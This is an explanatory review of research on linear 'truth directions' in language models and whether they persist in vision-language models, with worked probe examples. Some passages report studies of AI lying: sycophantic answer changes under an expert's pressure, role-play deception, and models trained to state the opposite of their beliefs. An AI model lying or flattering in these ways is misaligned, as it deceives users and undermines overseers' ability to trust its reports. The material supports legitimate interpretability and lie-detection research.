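# Do Language Models' Truth Directions Persist When the Evidence Is Visual?

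## What is a truth direction, and how does an image enter a language model?

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal states along which true statements separate from false ones. Researchers first found these directions in models that read only text, and they hope to use them to check whether a model's words match what it represents as true. Many models now also take in photographs, screenshots and video, and a direction that works on sentences may or may not work on these inputs.

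A model can judge the claim "the banana is yellow" from memory, from a written description such as "somebody painted the banana on the table blue", or from a photograph of a blue banana. From memory the claim comes out true, because nearly every ripe banana in the model's training text was yellow. From the description or the photograph it comes out false. People apply one notion of truth in all three situations. Does a model do something similar? Specifically, does a direction that separates true from false claims when the evidence is text still separate them when the evidence is an image, and does the model's behaviour still depend on that direction?

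### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) illustrates a layer with the prompt "New Orleans is in". A mechanism called attention adds information from "New", "Orleans" and "is" to the vector for "in". A small neural network then reworks each token's vector separately. The model predicts the next token solely from the vector at the last position in the last layer, so any information that makes "Louisiana" more likely than "banana" must have reached that position by then.

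The vector that a model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. Each layer adds to the hidden state from the layer below:

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + f(i, ℓ)

Here i is the token's position, ℓ is the layer, a is what attention contributes and f is what the small network contributes. In a technique called steering, researchers use this additive form by adding their own vector to a hidden state while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

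### Probes and the mass-mean direction

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a frozen model's hidden states. To build a truth probe, a researcher feeds the model many statements with known truth values, stores the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and fits the classifier to those vectors. The probe never sees the prompt. Most truth probes are linear:

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

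To compute θ · x, we multiply the matching entries of the weights θ and the hidden state x and add up the results. The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which is the probe's score for "true". The vector θ is the candidate truth direction. Researchers like linear probes because they can do only simple computations, so if one succeeds, the information was already easy to extract.

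The usual way to find θ is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed something simpler, the mass-mean direction. It is the mean hidden state of the true statements minus the mean hidden state of the false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. Two true statements sit at (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two false ones at (0, 1) and (−2, 3). Their means are (3, 2) and (−1, 2), so the mass-mean direction is the difference, (4, 0). To classify a point, we subtract the overall mean, (1, 2), and take the dot product with the direction. The true statements score 12 and 4, and the false ones score −4 and −12. Scores above zero count as true, and σ turns a score of 4 into 0.98.

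Logistic regression gives a different direction on the same four points. The two true statements differ along a slanting line, and so do the two false ones, perhaps because one statement in each pair is longer. Logistic regression finds the direction with the widest gap between the groups, which is (1, 1), at 45 degrees to the mass-mean direction. Both directions classify all four points correctly. But if the model stores truth along the horizontal axis, the logistic regression direction is tilted away from it because the tilt avoids interference from length. Marks and Tegmark gave this argument for preferring the mean difference. They also described a correction, based on the spread of the data, that tilts the boundary back when the test data resemble the training data, but they left it out when testing on new kinds of statement.

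Many studies evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.0. In the example, the true statement scores higher in all four pairings of a true statement with a false one, so the AUROC is 1.0. If the lower-scoring true statement scored −6 instead of 4, one of the four pairings would be out of order and the AUROC would fall to 0.75. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still put most cases on the wrong side of zero.

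### How researchers found truth directions in text

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without telling the probe which answers were right. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" attached and once with "No". They subtracted the average hidden state of each group, so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. Then they searched for a linear probe that met two demands: its scores for the two versions should add up to 1, and it should not sit on the fence by giving both 0.5. The loss they minimised has one term for each demand:

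L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

They called the method contrast-consistent search and ran it on six models and ten datasets. Its mean accuracy was 71.2%, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. (The means leave out T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets.) In a smaller experiment that drew more interest, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to tempt the model into further mistakes. UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of contrast-consistent search went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's hidden states still held the right answers when its output was wrong. The bad examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this finding rests mainly on UnifiedQA.

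Marks and Tegmark worked with labelled statements and three sizes of LLaMA-2, Meta's language model of 2023. They wrote simple statements from templates, so that the model would almost certainly know the answers:

- locations ("The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine")
- translations ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", which is false)
- comparisons of two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine
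- negations of the city and translation statements, and pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or"

To choose which hidden states to probe, Marks and Tegmark ran the model on the true statement that Toronto is in Canada, then copied the hidden states from that run, one at a time, into a run on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. Copying the hidden states at the statement's last word or closing full stop shifted the model's output towards "TRUE", so they fitted their probes at the full stop.

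The probes transferred well in the two larger models. After training only on number comparisons, they classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. Such probes might, however, detect likely text instead of true text. Negated statements help to distinguish the two, because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes only on likely and unlikely continuations of non-factual text. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones.

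To steer the model, they then showed it two translations already labelled true or false, followed by a third for it to label, and added the truth direction to the hidden states of the third. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels a false statement as true as confidently as it does a true one. With directions from the city statements and their negations, the mass-mean direction scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression scored 0.33. When they pushed true statements towards false, the scores were 0.97 and 0.52. In the 70-billion-parameter model the gap narrowed, and logistic regression was slightly ahead for true statements. Two probes with similar accuracy can therefore find directions that differ widely in how much they change the model's labels.

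Successful steering may not show that a direction represents truth. The mass-mean direction from merely likely text classified truth badly, but still scored 0.70 at making the 13-billion-parameter model treat false statements as true. This may be because truth and likelihood almost coincide in the translations used for that test. Later text-only work has also narrowed the general claim about truth directions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found them reliable mainly for factual recall, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found both broad and narrow ones.

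### How an image gets in

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The language model inside a VLM is called its language backbone.

*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) lists the parts of LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM that illustrates these steps. The model's vision encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces one vector for each of the 576 patches. The language model can't use these vectors directly, so the connector, here a small two-layer network, converts each into a vector of the size that the backbone uses for words. The converted vectors, often called visual tokens,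 then join the question's tokens in one sequence, and the backbone applies the same attention and layers to both. It receives the banana's blue as numbers spread over many visual tokens, and the word "blue" does not appear in the input.

The training order gives a reason to expect that text directions might carry over to images. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) first froze the original LLaVA's encoder and language model and trained only the connector, at that time a single matrix, on about 595,000 images with captions. The connector therefore had to learn to produce vectors that an unchanged text model could already use. They then trained the language model and connector together. LLaVA-1.5's backbone, Vicuna, descends from Llama 2, the family in which Marks and Tegmark found their truth directions.

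Newer models keep the three parts but change the backbone more. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one visual token. The Qwen Team trained the connector alone on 67 billion tokens and then the whole model on about two trillion more, which gives any inherited direction far more opportunity to change. Qwen3-VL also adds visual information directly to the hidden states of the backbone's first three layers, so the image no longer enters only through the input sequence.

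Some developers skip the text-only stage. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, describe starting from an off-the-shelf text model as traditional, and report growing interest in mixing in images from the beginning. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) lists Llama 4 and Gemini among the models trained this way. Such a model was never text-only, so any truth direction it has that is common to text and images formed while it was learning from both.

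Most probes of VLMs read the hidden state at the final token of the prompt. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final token can draw on the whole image and the whole question. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav et al., 2024) traced how information reaches that token in four LLaVA models by blocking attention between chosen positions and measuring how much the prediction worsened. In the lower and middle layers, information moved from the image to the question tokens, first about the whole scene and then about the objects relevant to the question. In the higher layers, it moved on to the final token.

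Probe scores are consistent with this. Kogilathota and colleagues trained probes on eight VLMs to predict, before the model produced any words, whether its answer would contain a hallucination, meaning content that the image does not support. Probes at the final text token averaged an AUROC of 0.87, while probes on the encoder's output and on the last visual token each averaged about 0.69. Part of this gap is expected, because the visual tokens come before the question and cannot contain information about it. In one model, FastVLM, the final text token scored lowest of the three. The probes were small non-linear networks, so their scores do not show that a single direction carries the signal.

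### Five things a "truth probe" may track

A probe learns whatever separates the two labelled groups in its training data. That may be any of several properties, and papers do not always distinguish them. Suppose somebody recolours a photo of a yellow banana so that the banana looks blue. A user shows a VLM the picture and asks "Is the banana yellow?", and the model answers "yes".

| What the probe tracks | What decides the label | In this case |
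|---|---|---|
| World truth of "the banana is yellow" | The world, whatever the prompt contains | True: the real banana was yellow |
| Grounded truth of the same claim | The evidence in the prompt | False: the picture shows a blue banana |
| Answer correctness | Whether the model's own answer is right, here judged by the picture | Wrong |
| Uncertainty | How the model spreads its probability over the possible answers | Low if "yes" had 99%, high if it had 55% |
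| What the model believes | What the model represents as so and relies on | Unknown from the answer alone |

If the model had answered "no", its answer would have been correct, but the claim's world truth and grounded truth would not have changed. Uncertainty is also a separate property, because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

A claim's world truth and grounded truth can differ even when the evidence is text. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave text-only models a written description of a picture and a claim about the same picture. They had trained one linear probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using such claims without any description. Adding a description that supported the claim raised the probe's average score from 0.50 to 0.67, and adding one that contradicted it lowered the score to 0.31. The probe therefore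 responded to evidence in the prompt, but crudely. An unrelated description shifted the score about as much as a relevant one, and the score stayed high, at 0.71, when the prompt labelled the supporting description incorrect.

Belief is the hardest of the five to establish. In the example, the model may be making an honest mistake, representing the banana as yellow because of its language prior, the answer it favours from training before it uses the image. Or it may be knowingly saying something false, representing the banana as blue but answering "yes" to please the user. A probe can score well without showing which of these is happening. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who predicts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are right and are based on the uncle's tips, but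 the uncle does not believe them. The paper also lists properties that nearly coincide with truth in a typical training set, such as being commonly believed or easy to verify online. A probe could be detecting any of these instead of truth.

In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Uniformity requires the same representation of truth across different subjects, and images are a severe test of this. Use requires that the model rely on the representation to produce its output, which is why steering experiments matter.

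Other researchers define belief by behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) looks for answers that stay consistent across related questions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) treats a stance as the model's belief if its ordinary assistant persona repeats it over five samples with no incentive to lie. It then drops every question on which that stance is factually wrong. This makes lies easy to label, but belief and truth always agree in the resulting dataset, so researchers cannot use it to tell which of the two a probe has found. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs.

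These differences don't show up in ordinary photographs. If a photographed banana is yellow and the model says so, world truth, grounded truth and answer correctness all have the same label, and a probe trained on thousands of such examples could be detecting any of the three. Only cases where the labels differ can show which one it detects, so some experimenters recolour familiar objects to create such cases.

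Two common tests measure object hallucination, in which a model claims that an image contains an object that is not there. POPE (Li et al., 2023, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*) consists of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", about objects that are present and objects that are absent. CHAIR (Rohrbach et al., 2018, *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*) measures how often captions mention objects that are not in the image, either as a share of all objects mentioned or as the share of sentences that contain such an object.

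Researchers can train two different probes on the same POPE questions, depending on what they label. If they use the picture to label the claim "there is a chair" as true or false, they train a probe for grounded truth. If they label the model's reply as right or wrong, they train a probe for answer correctness. The two sets of labels are identical when the model always answers "yes" and exact opposites when it always answers "no".

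## How general are truth directions when all the evidence is text?

A truth probe's AUROC can fall sharply even when all the evidence is text and only the grammar, the kind of claim or the surrounding passage changes. Researchers need to know how large these text-only losses are before they can attribute a loss to an image. Suppose a probe separates true from false sentences almost perfectly, but its AUROC falls to 0.60 when the evidence is a photograph. The photograph may be the cause, but a text-only change can lower AUROC by as much.

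### Why "not" can reverse a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann had found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi measured this failure layer by layer. At each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they trained a linear probe on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes ranked new affirmative statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. Chance is 0.5, so a score near 0 means that the probes ranked false statements above true ones almost every time, and the signal was present with its sign reversed. In the middle layers, probes trained on affirmative statements worked on negated ones too.

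Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, had already explained such failures with two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but runs the opposite way, from true to false, when the statement is negated. They approximated each hidden state as:

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

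Here μ is the average hidden state for statements with the same topic and polarity, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The two directions are added together in affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of both.

Suppose μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). True affirmative statements sit at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so the mass-mean direction is (2, 4). True negated statements sit at (1, −2) and score −6, while false ones score +6, so the probe gets every negated statement wrong. If t_P shrinks to (0, 0.5), the mass-mean direction becomes (2, 1), true negated statements score 1.5, and the probe gets them all right. In general, such a probe gets negated statements wrong when t_P is longer than t_G, gets them right when t_G is longer, and does no better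 than chance when the two are equally long.

The layer-by-layer results fit this account. Poulis and colleagues calculated the fraction of truth-related variation in the hidden states that each direction explains. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each explained about 0.33. In later layers, t_G became dominant and t_P's share declined. The two-direction picture may therefore describe one stage of the model's processing, and whether a probe fails on negation may depend on which layer the researcher chose.

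Bürger and colleagues also built a classifier on t_G, with a correction for polarity, and compared it with two older methods on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct:

| Test | Classifier based on t_G | Logistic regression | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics left out of training | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 95% | 79% | 73% |

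In one of the role-play scenarios, an estate agent needs to sell a house with hidden termites. One of the researchers sorted the model's 208 replies by hand, and the percentages cover only the 104 that were clearly lies or clearly truthful. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and 26 scenarios. The researchers could still separate true from false statements about cities after removing both directions from the hidden states, so some truth-related signals are specific to a topic.

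In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether t_G might be a mixture of other features that could stop occurring together in, say, French text. Bürger replied that the experiments could not rule this out, because nobody can test every change in the input. The paper lists models that take several kinds of input as an open question.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that failures on negation come more from weak models than from weak probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four, and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B succeeded on all six. A probe can meet this lenient standard and still make many mistakes. They also probed only one layer per model.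 In Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P about equally strong, so the choice of layer may explain some of the failures.

### Different kinds of truth

Negation changes the grammar of a claim but not its subject. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues varied the kind of truth instead. They used five types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
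- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (judgments about whether an action is wrong)

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on each type scored above 0.95 on new examples of that type and transferred well to the other four. A probe trained on definitions, for instance, scored 0.99 on empirical facts.

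The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two further datasets. For the first, on sycophantic lying, the researchers recorded the model's answers to science questions, then repeated the questions with a short biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a case as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the expert. The honest cases used the same biography and question, but the expert favoured the model's original answer. For the second dataset, which they called expectation-inverted, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then violated the user's expectation, so they labelled it a lie.

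The sycophancy result is more worrying than the expectation-inverted one. In the expectation-inverted data, the labels are the opposite of literal truth, so a perfect probe for literal truth would score 0, and a low score alone is not evidence against a probe. A probe trained on those inverted labels scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types, as one might expect if it had partly learned truth backwards. Inverted labels do not explain the sycophancy failure. The probes still failed when the researchers kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so that every sycophantic lie was also a false answer.

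However, a probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. So one direction works for every type, but training on a single type does not find it. In 2024, Liu, Chen and colleagues had looked for a boundary between correct and incorrect outputs that holds across tasks (*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*). According to Ying and colleagues, probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

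The spectrum hypothesis is that truth directions of every degree of generality coexist in the same hidden states. To test it, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, and trained another on what was left. They repeated this until they had five general directions at right angles to one another. The first classified between 85% and 100% of cases correctly, depending on the domain. After removing the general directions, they found others that worked in one domain but performed near chance elsewhere.

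A general direction may still have little effect on what the model does. When the researchers steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions, most domain-specific directions widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers, by 0.05 on average. The general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Both effects are small. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones, with only the specific ones affecting the output. Such a direction could help someone monitor a model without showing how the model decides.

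Later training can also move truth directions apart. Probes trained on the ordinary types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-70B, but only 0.62 in the chat version. Turning a text model into a VLM usually involves further training, so a direction that was general in the text model may not be general in the VLM.

Two other text-only studies are consistent with models having several related truth directions. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares fourteen small models, each with a separate truth axis for every category of fact. The axes are arranged similarly across the models. Agreement is positive for all 91 pairs of models and averages 0.798 after a correction for measurement error. The pattern is absent from the initial token vectors, so it arises inside the layers. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across 16 models,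 the directions for "is true" and "is false" are not exact opposites. A low score for "true" may therefore not mean that a model represents the claim as false, which matters for detecting knowing falsehoods.

How well a probe transfers also depends on how much work it takes to check a claim. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single facts transferred well to pairs of facts but badly to claims that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Even a probe trained on counting over two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with one operation did much worse on arithmetic with two or three.

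Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement also produced a truth direction almost at right angles to the original in many layers. Most tests of VLMs ask questions, while many text probes are trained on bare statements, so comparing the two may change the prompt form as well as the modality.

### Measuring whether two directions agree

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine can mislead because a hidden state may have thousands of entries but vary along only a few directions. In Ying and colleagues' data, hidden states had 8,192 entries but fewer than 100 effective dimensions. If two probes differ mostly along directions in which the data barely vary, they can have a low cosine and still give nearly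 the same scores.

Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weight vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data, which describes how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Suppose a hidden state has two independent entries, with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposed. But their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the first entry accounts for most of the variation in both probes' scores. The two probes therefore rank most cases alike.

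The Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which helps explain why it predicts transfer so well. If one probe separates the test data almost perfectly, another with closely correlated scores will usually separate them too. Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations, it always accounted for at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 1%.

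Computing the measure requires hidden states from the new domain and a probe trained there, so it cannot predict transfer without data from that domain. It is still useful for comparing text with images, because an ordinary cosine near zero between a text truth direction and an image truth direction is weak evidence that the two differ.

### Unfamiliar wording

All the transfer tests so far apply an already trained probe to new material. If the probe fails, the new material may still contain a clear truth signal along another direction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the signal itself weakens. They altered true and false statements, then trained and tested new probes on the altered text. The alterations included typos, extra punctuation, translation into French and Spanish, and Yoda's inverted word order ("Much to learn, you still have").

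To measure how far a statement was from ordinary training text, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Haller and colleagues checked this measure on OLMo, a model with public training data, and found that statements with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases rarer in that data.

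The researchers trained more than 2,000 probes on ten models from four families. On simple true-or-false statements, probes of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and lost accuracy as perplexity rose. The slope of this decline, which is more negative when accuracy falls faster, was −0.43 for the linear probe on simple statements. For a small non-linear probe, it was −0.46 on the same statements and −1.76 on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Larger models were not more robust. With the non-linear probe, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had the steepest slope, at −1.53, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 had the shallowest, at −0.07. Probe accuracy fell about as fast on questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form as on the rest.

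The probes were new each time, so a rotated truth direction cannot explain these losses. But the model may have failed to understand the garbled sentences. Llama 3.1 8B's own true-or-false judgments got worse faster than the probes did, with a slope of −0.64. The results therefore show that the truth signal weakens, but not that it is more fragile than the rest of the sentence's meaning. Translation lowered AUROC sharply but barely changed perplexity, which is hard to explain by resemblance to training text.

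Negation caused no loss in this study, at least for the non-linear probe. Haller and colleagues concluded that earlier failures on negation came from the trained probes, not the model's representations, whereas Bao and colleagues had attributed them to the models. The two results are compatible because a model's representations can clearly separate true from false negated statements along a different direction from the one that separates affirmative statements.

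### How a written passage changes the signal

An image, like a written passage, can determine whether a later claim is supported. Schouten and colleagues, whose written picture descriptions moved claims up or down a truth direction, also trained probes on prompts that already contained a description, and these probes responded much more strongly. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average score for a claim was 0.90 after a supporting description and 0.10 after a contradicting one, compared with 0.67 and 0.31 for the probe trained without descriptions. Unrelated descriptions mattered less than they had for that probe, but still moved the score about 0.7 times as far as relevant ones. When the prompt labelled a supporting description incorrect, the score was still 0.81. Training with descriptions therefore made the probe more sensitive to evidence, but the score still did not reliably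 track what the evidence supported.

Schouten and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these positions when it draws an inference. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, they steered a premise's hidden states towards "false" without changing its words. Claims that followed from the premise then scored lower, by up to about ten percentage points, and claims that contradicted it scored higher. The position of one statement along the direction thus partly determines the position of the next. The effect is modest, but this is some of the best evidence that a model uses a truth direction when it reasons from context.

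Context can also change the direction itself. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, asked four models to support or reject each of several thousand statements, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the hidden state for the false response from the one for the true response and called the difference a truth vector. They then measured how much the passage rotated this vector and changed its length.

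Rotating the truth vector harms an existing probe. If a passage rotates the vector by an angle θ and multiplies its length by r, the gap between true and false statements along the old direction is multiplied by r·cos θ. With the length unchanged, a 60-degree rotation halves the gap, and a 90-degree rotation removes it. Lengthening the vector without rotating it widens the gap, though the probe may need a new threshold.

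In all four models, the vectors with and without context were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and more closely aligned in the middle ones. The angle between them was smallest near layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller ones, but it never reached zero. In the final layer, changes in length were mostly small. The largest average increase in squared length was 34%, or about 16% in length, and some vectors shrank.

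Passages that contradicted what the models had learned rotated the vectors more than passages that agreed with it. In Llama's final layer, contradicting passages rotated them 13 to 22 degrees more than random text did, depending on the kind of random text. Agreeing passages rotated them between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more than random text. If images act like passages, a photograph of a blue banana should disturb a text truth direction more than one of a yellow banana.

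This argument has a gap. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both of its truth vectors but leave their lengths and the angle between them unchanged. The measurements therefore show how context changes the difference between supporting and rejecting a statement, whether or not the statement is true. Adarsh and colleagues do report that steering along these vectors reliably flips the models' outputs, which links the vectors to behaviour but not specifically to truth.

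Probes can still transfer partly when the truth direction rotates. Bao and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for plain factual statements, then applied them to answers and summaries based on a supplied passage. The probes generally did better than chance, and they did better still when the prompt included examples or listed the possible answers. Probes trained on world truth therefore carry over in part to grounded truth, at least when the passage is ordinary prose.

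### What each reading predicts for images

These results support three broad readings. On the universal reading, capable models have one main truth direction, and failures come from poor training data or the wrong layer. On the spectrum reading, general and specific directions coexist. On the brittle reading, the signal depends on how closely the input resembles what the model saw in training. The readings make different predictions about claims that a VLM must check against an image:

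| Reading | Text probe, applied unchanged | New probe, trained on image-based claims | Probe trained on text and images together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Ranks claims well, perhaps with a new threshold | Little better than the text probe | Little better than the text probe |
| Spectrum | Works for some kinds of claim and fails for others | Works well | Works well for both |
| Brittle | Works poorly, especially for unusual images | Also works poorly for unusual images | Does not recover the lost signal |

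The spectrum reading fits the text evidence best. It is consistent with the good transfer between ordinary kinds of fact, the failure on sycophancy and the success of joint training, whereas a strictly universal reading is hard to reconcile with the sycophancy result. The universal reading is still a fair description of simple facts in the middle layers of capable models. The brittle reading is compatible with either of the others, since a direction can be general across subjects and still weaken when the input is unfamiliar. Its prediction for images is the least certain, because a VLM's later training may include so many pictures that ordinary photographs are no longer unfamiliar.

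Even if a probe clearly failed on images, researchers would need a matching test in text to tell whether the images caused the failure. A probe trained on "The city of Paris is in France" might fail on "There are five chairs in the picture" because the claim requires counting, and it might do just as badly if a sentence listed the chairs.

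## What would show that a truth direction persists across text and images?

A researcher who reports that a truth direction persists in images may mean any of four things. The weakest is that some probe can separate true claims about images from false ones. The strongest is that the direction found in text changes the model's output about an image.

### Four claims of rising strength

| Claim | Test | What success leaves open |
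|---|---|---|
| Visual truth is decodable | Train a new probe on claims about images and test it on new claims | Whether the probe has anything to do with the text direction |
| The text direction ranks visual claims correctly | Apply the text probe unchanged and compute its AUROC | Whether the same cut-off between true and false works for images |
| The text threshold carries over | Keep the text probe's cut-off as well and measure accuracy | Whether the model relies on the direction |
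| The direction changes answers about images | Steer the model along it and record the answers | Whether the direction represents truth or, say, a preference for "yes" |

A new probe may have thousands of weights, so it can succeed by learning the task from its own training data. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) checks for this in VLMs by shuffling the labels and retraining the probe. If a probe does well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones, its score reflects information in the hidden states.

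Correct ranking is good evidence of a shared direction, but an overseer judging a single claim has nothing to rank it against and needs a fixed threshold. Thresholds are fragile even in text. Cooney notes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that small changes to their strategic deception probe, such as the choice of layer, greatly altered how much deception it caught. Cooney rebuilt the probe and matched its published performance only with the threshold rule in the released code, which pools the scores of individual tokens. The paper describes a different rule, which averages the scores within each text first.

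A strong case for persistence needs results from both classification and steering, because a direction can do well at one and badly at the other. Marks and Tegmark's direction from merely likely text steers well but classifies badly, and the general direction in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* does the reverse.

### A worked example

Suppose we project each hidden state onto the text truth direction, so that each claim gets one score. Within each group, the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC then depends only on the gap between the average true claim and the average false one:

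AUROC = Φ(gap / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The √2 appears because comparing a true claim with a false one involves the noise of both.

When the evidence is text, true claims score +2 on average and false ones −2, a gap of 4. The AUROC is about 0.998, and a threshold of 0 classifies 98% of the claims correctly.

When the evidence is an image, true claims average +5 and false ones +3. The gap is now 2, so the AUROC is still about 0.92. But nearly every score is above the text probe's threshold of 0, so the probe classifies almost every claim as true, and its accuracy is about 50% if half the claims are false. Moving the threshold to 4 raises the accuracy to 84%. The direction therefore carries over to images with a weaker signal, but the probe needs a new threshold.

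Now suppose that true and false image claims differ only along a second axis, perpendicular to the first. True claims average (4, 1) and false ones (4, −1). The text probe uses only the first coordinate, which has the same average for both groups, so its AUROC is 0.5. A probe trained on images uses the second coordinate and has an AUROC of 0.92.

| Evidence | True claims | False claims | Text probe: AUROC | Text probe: accuracy at 0 | Image-trained probe: AUROC |
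|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 0.998 | 98% | 0.5 |
| Image, same axis | (5, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.92 | 50% | 0.92 |
| Image, perpendicular axis | (4, 1) | (4, −1) | 0.5 | 50% | 0.92 |

(The 0.5 in the top row is for a probe trained on the perpendicular axis.)

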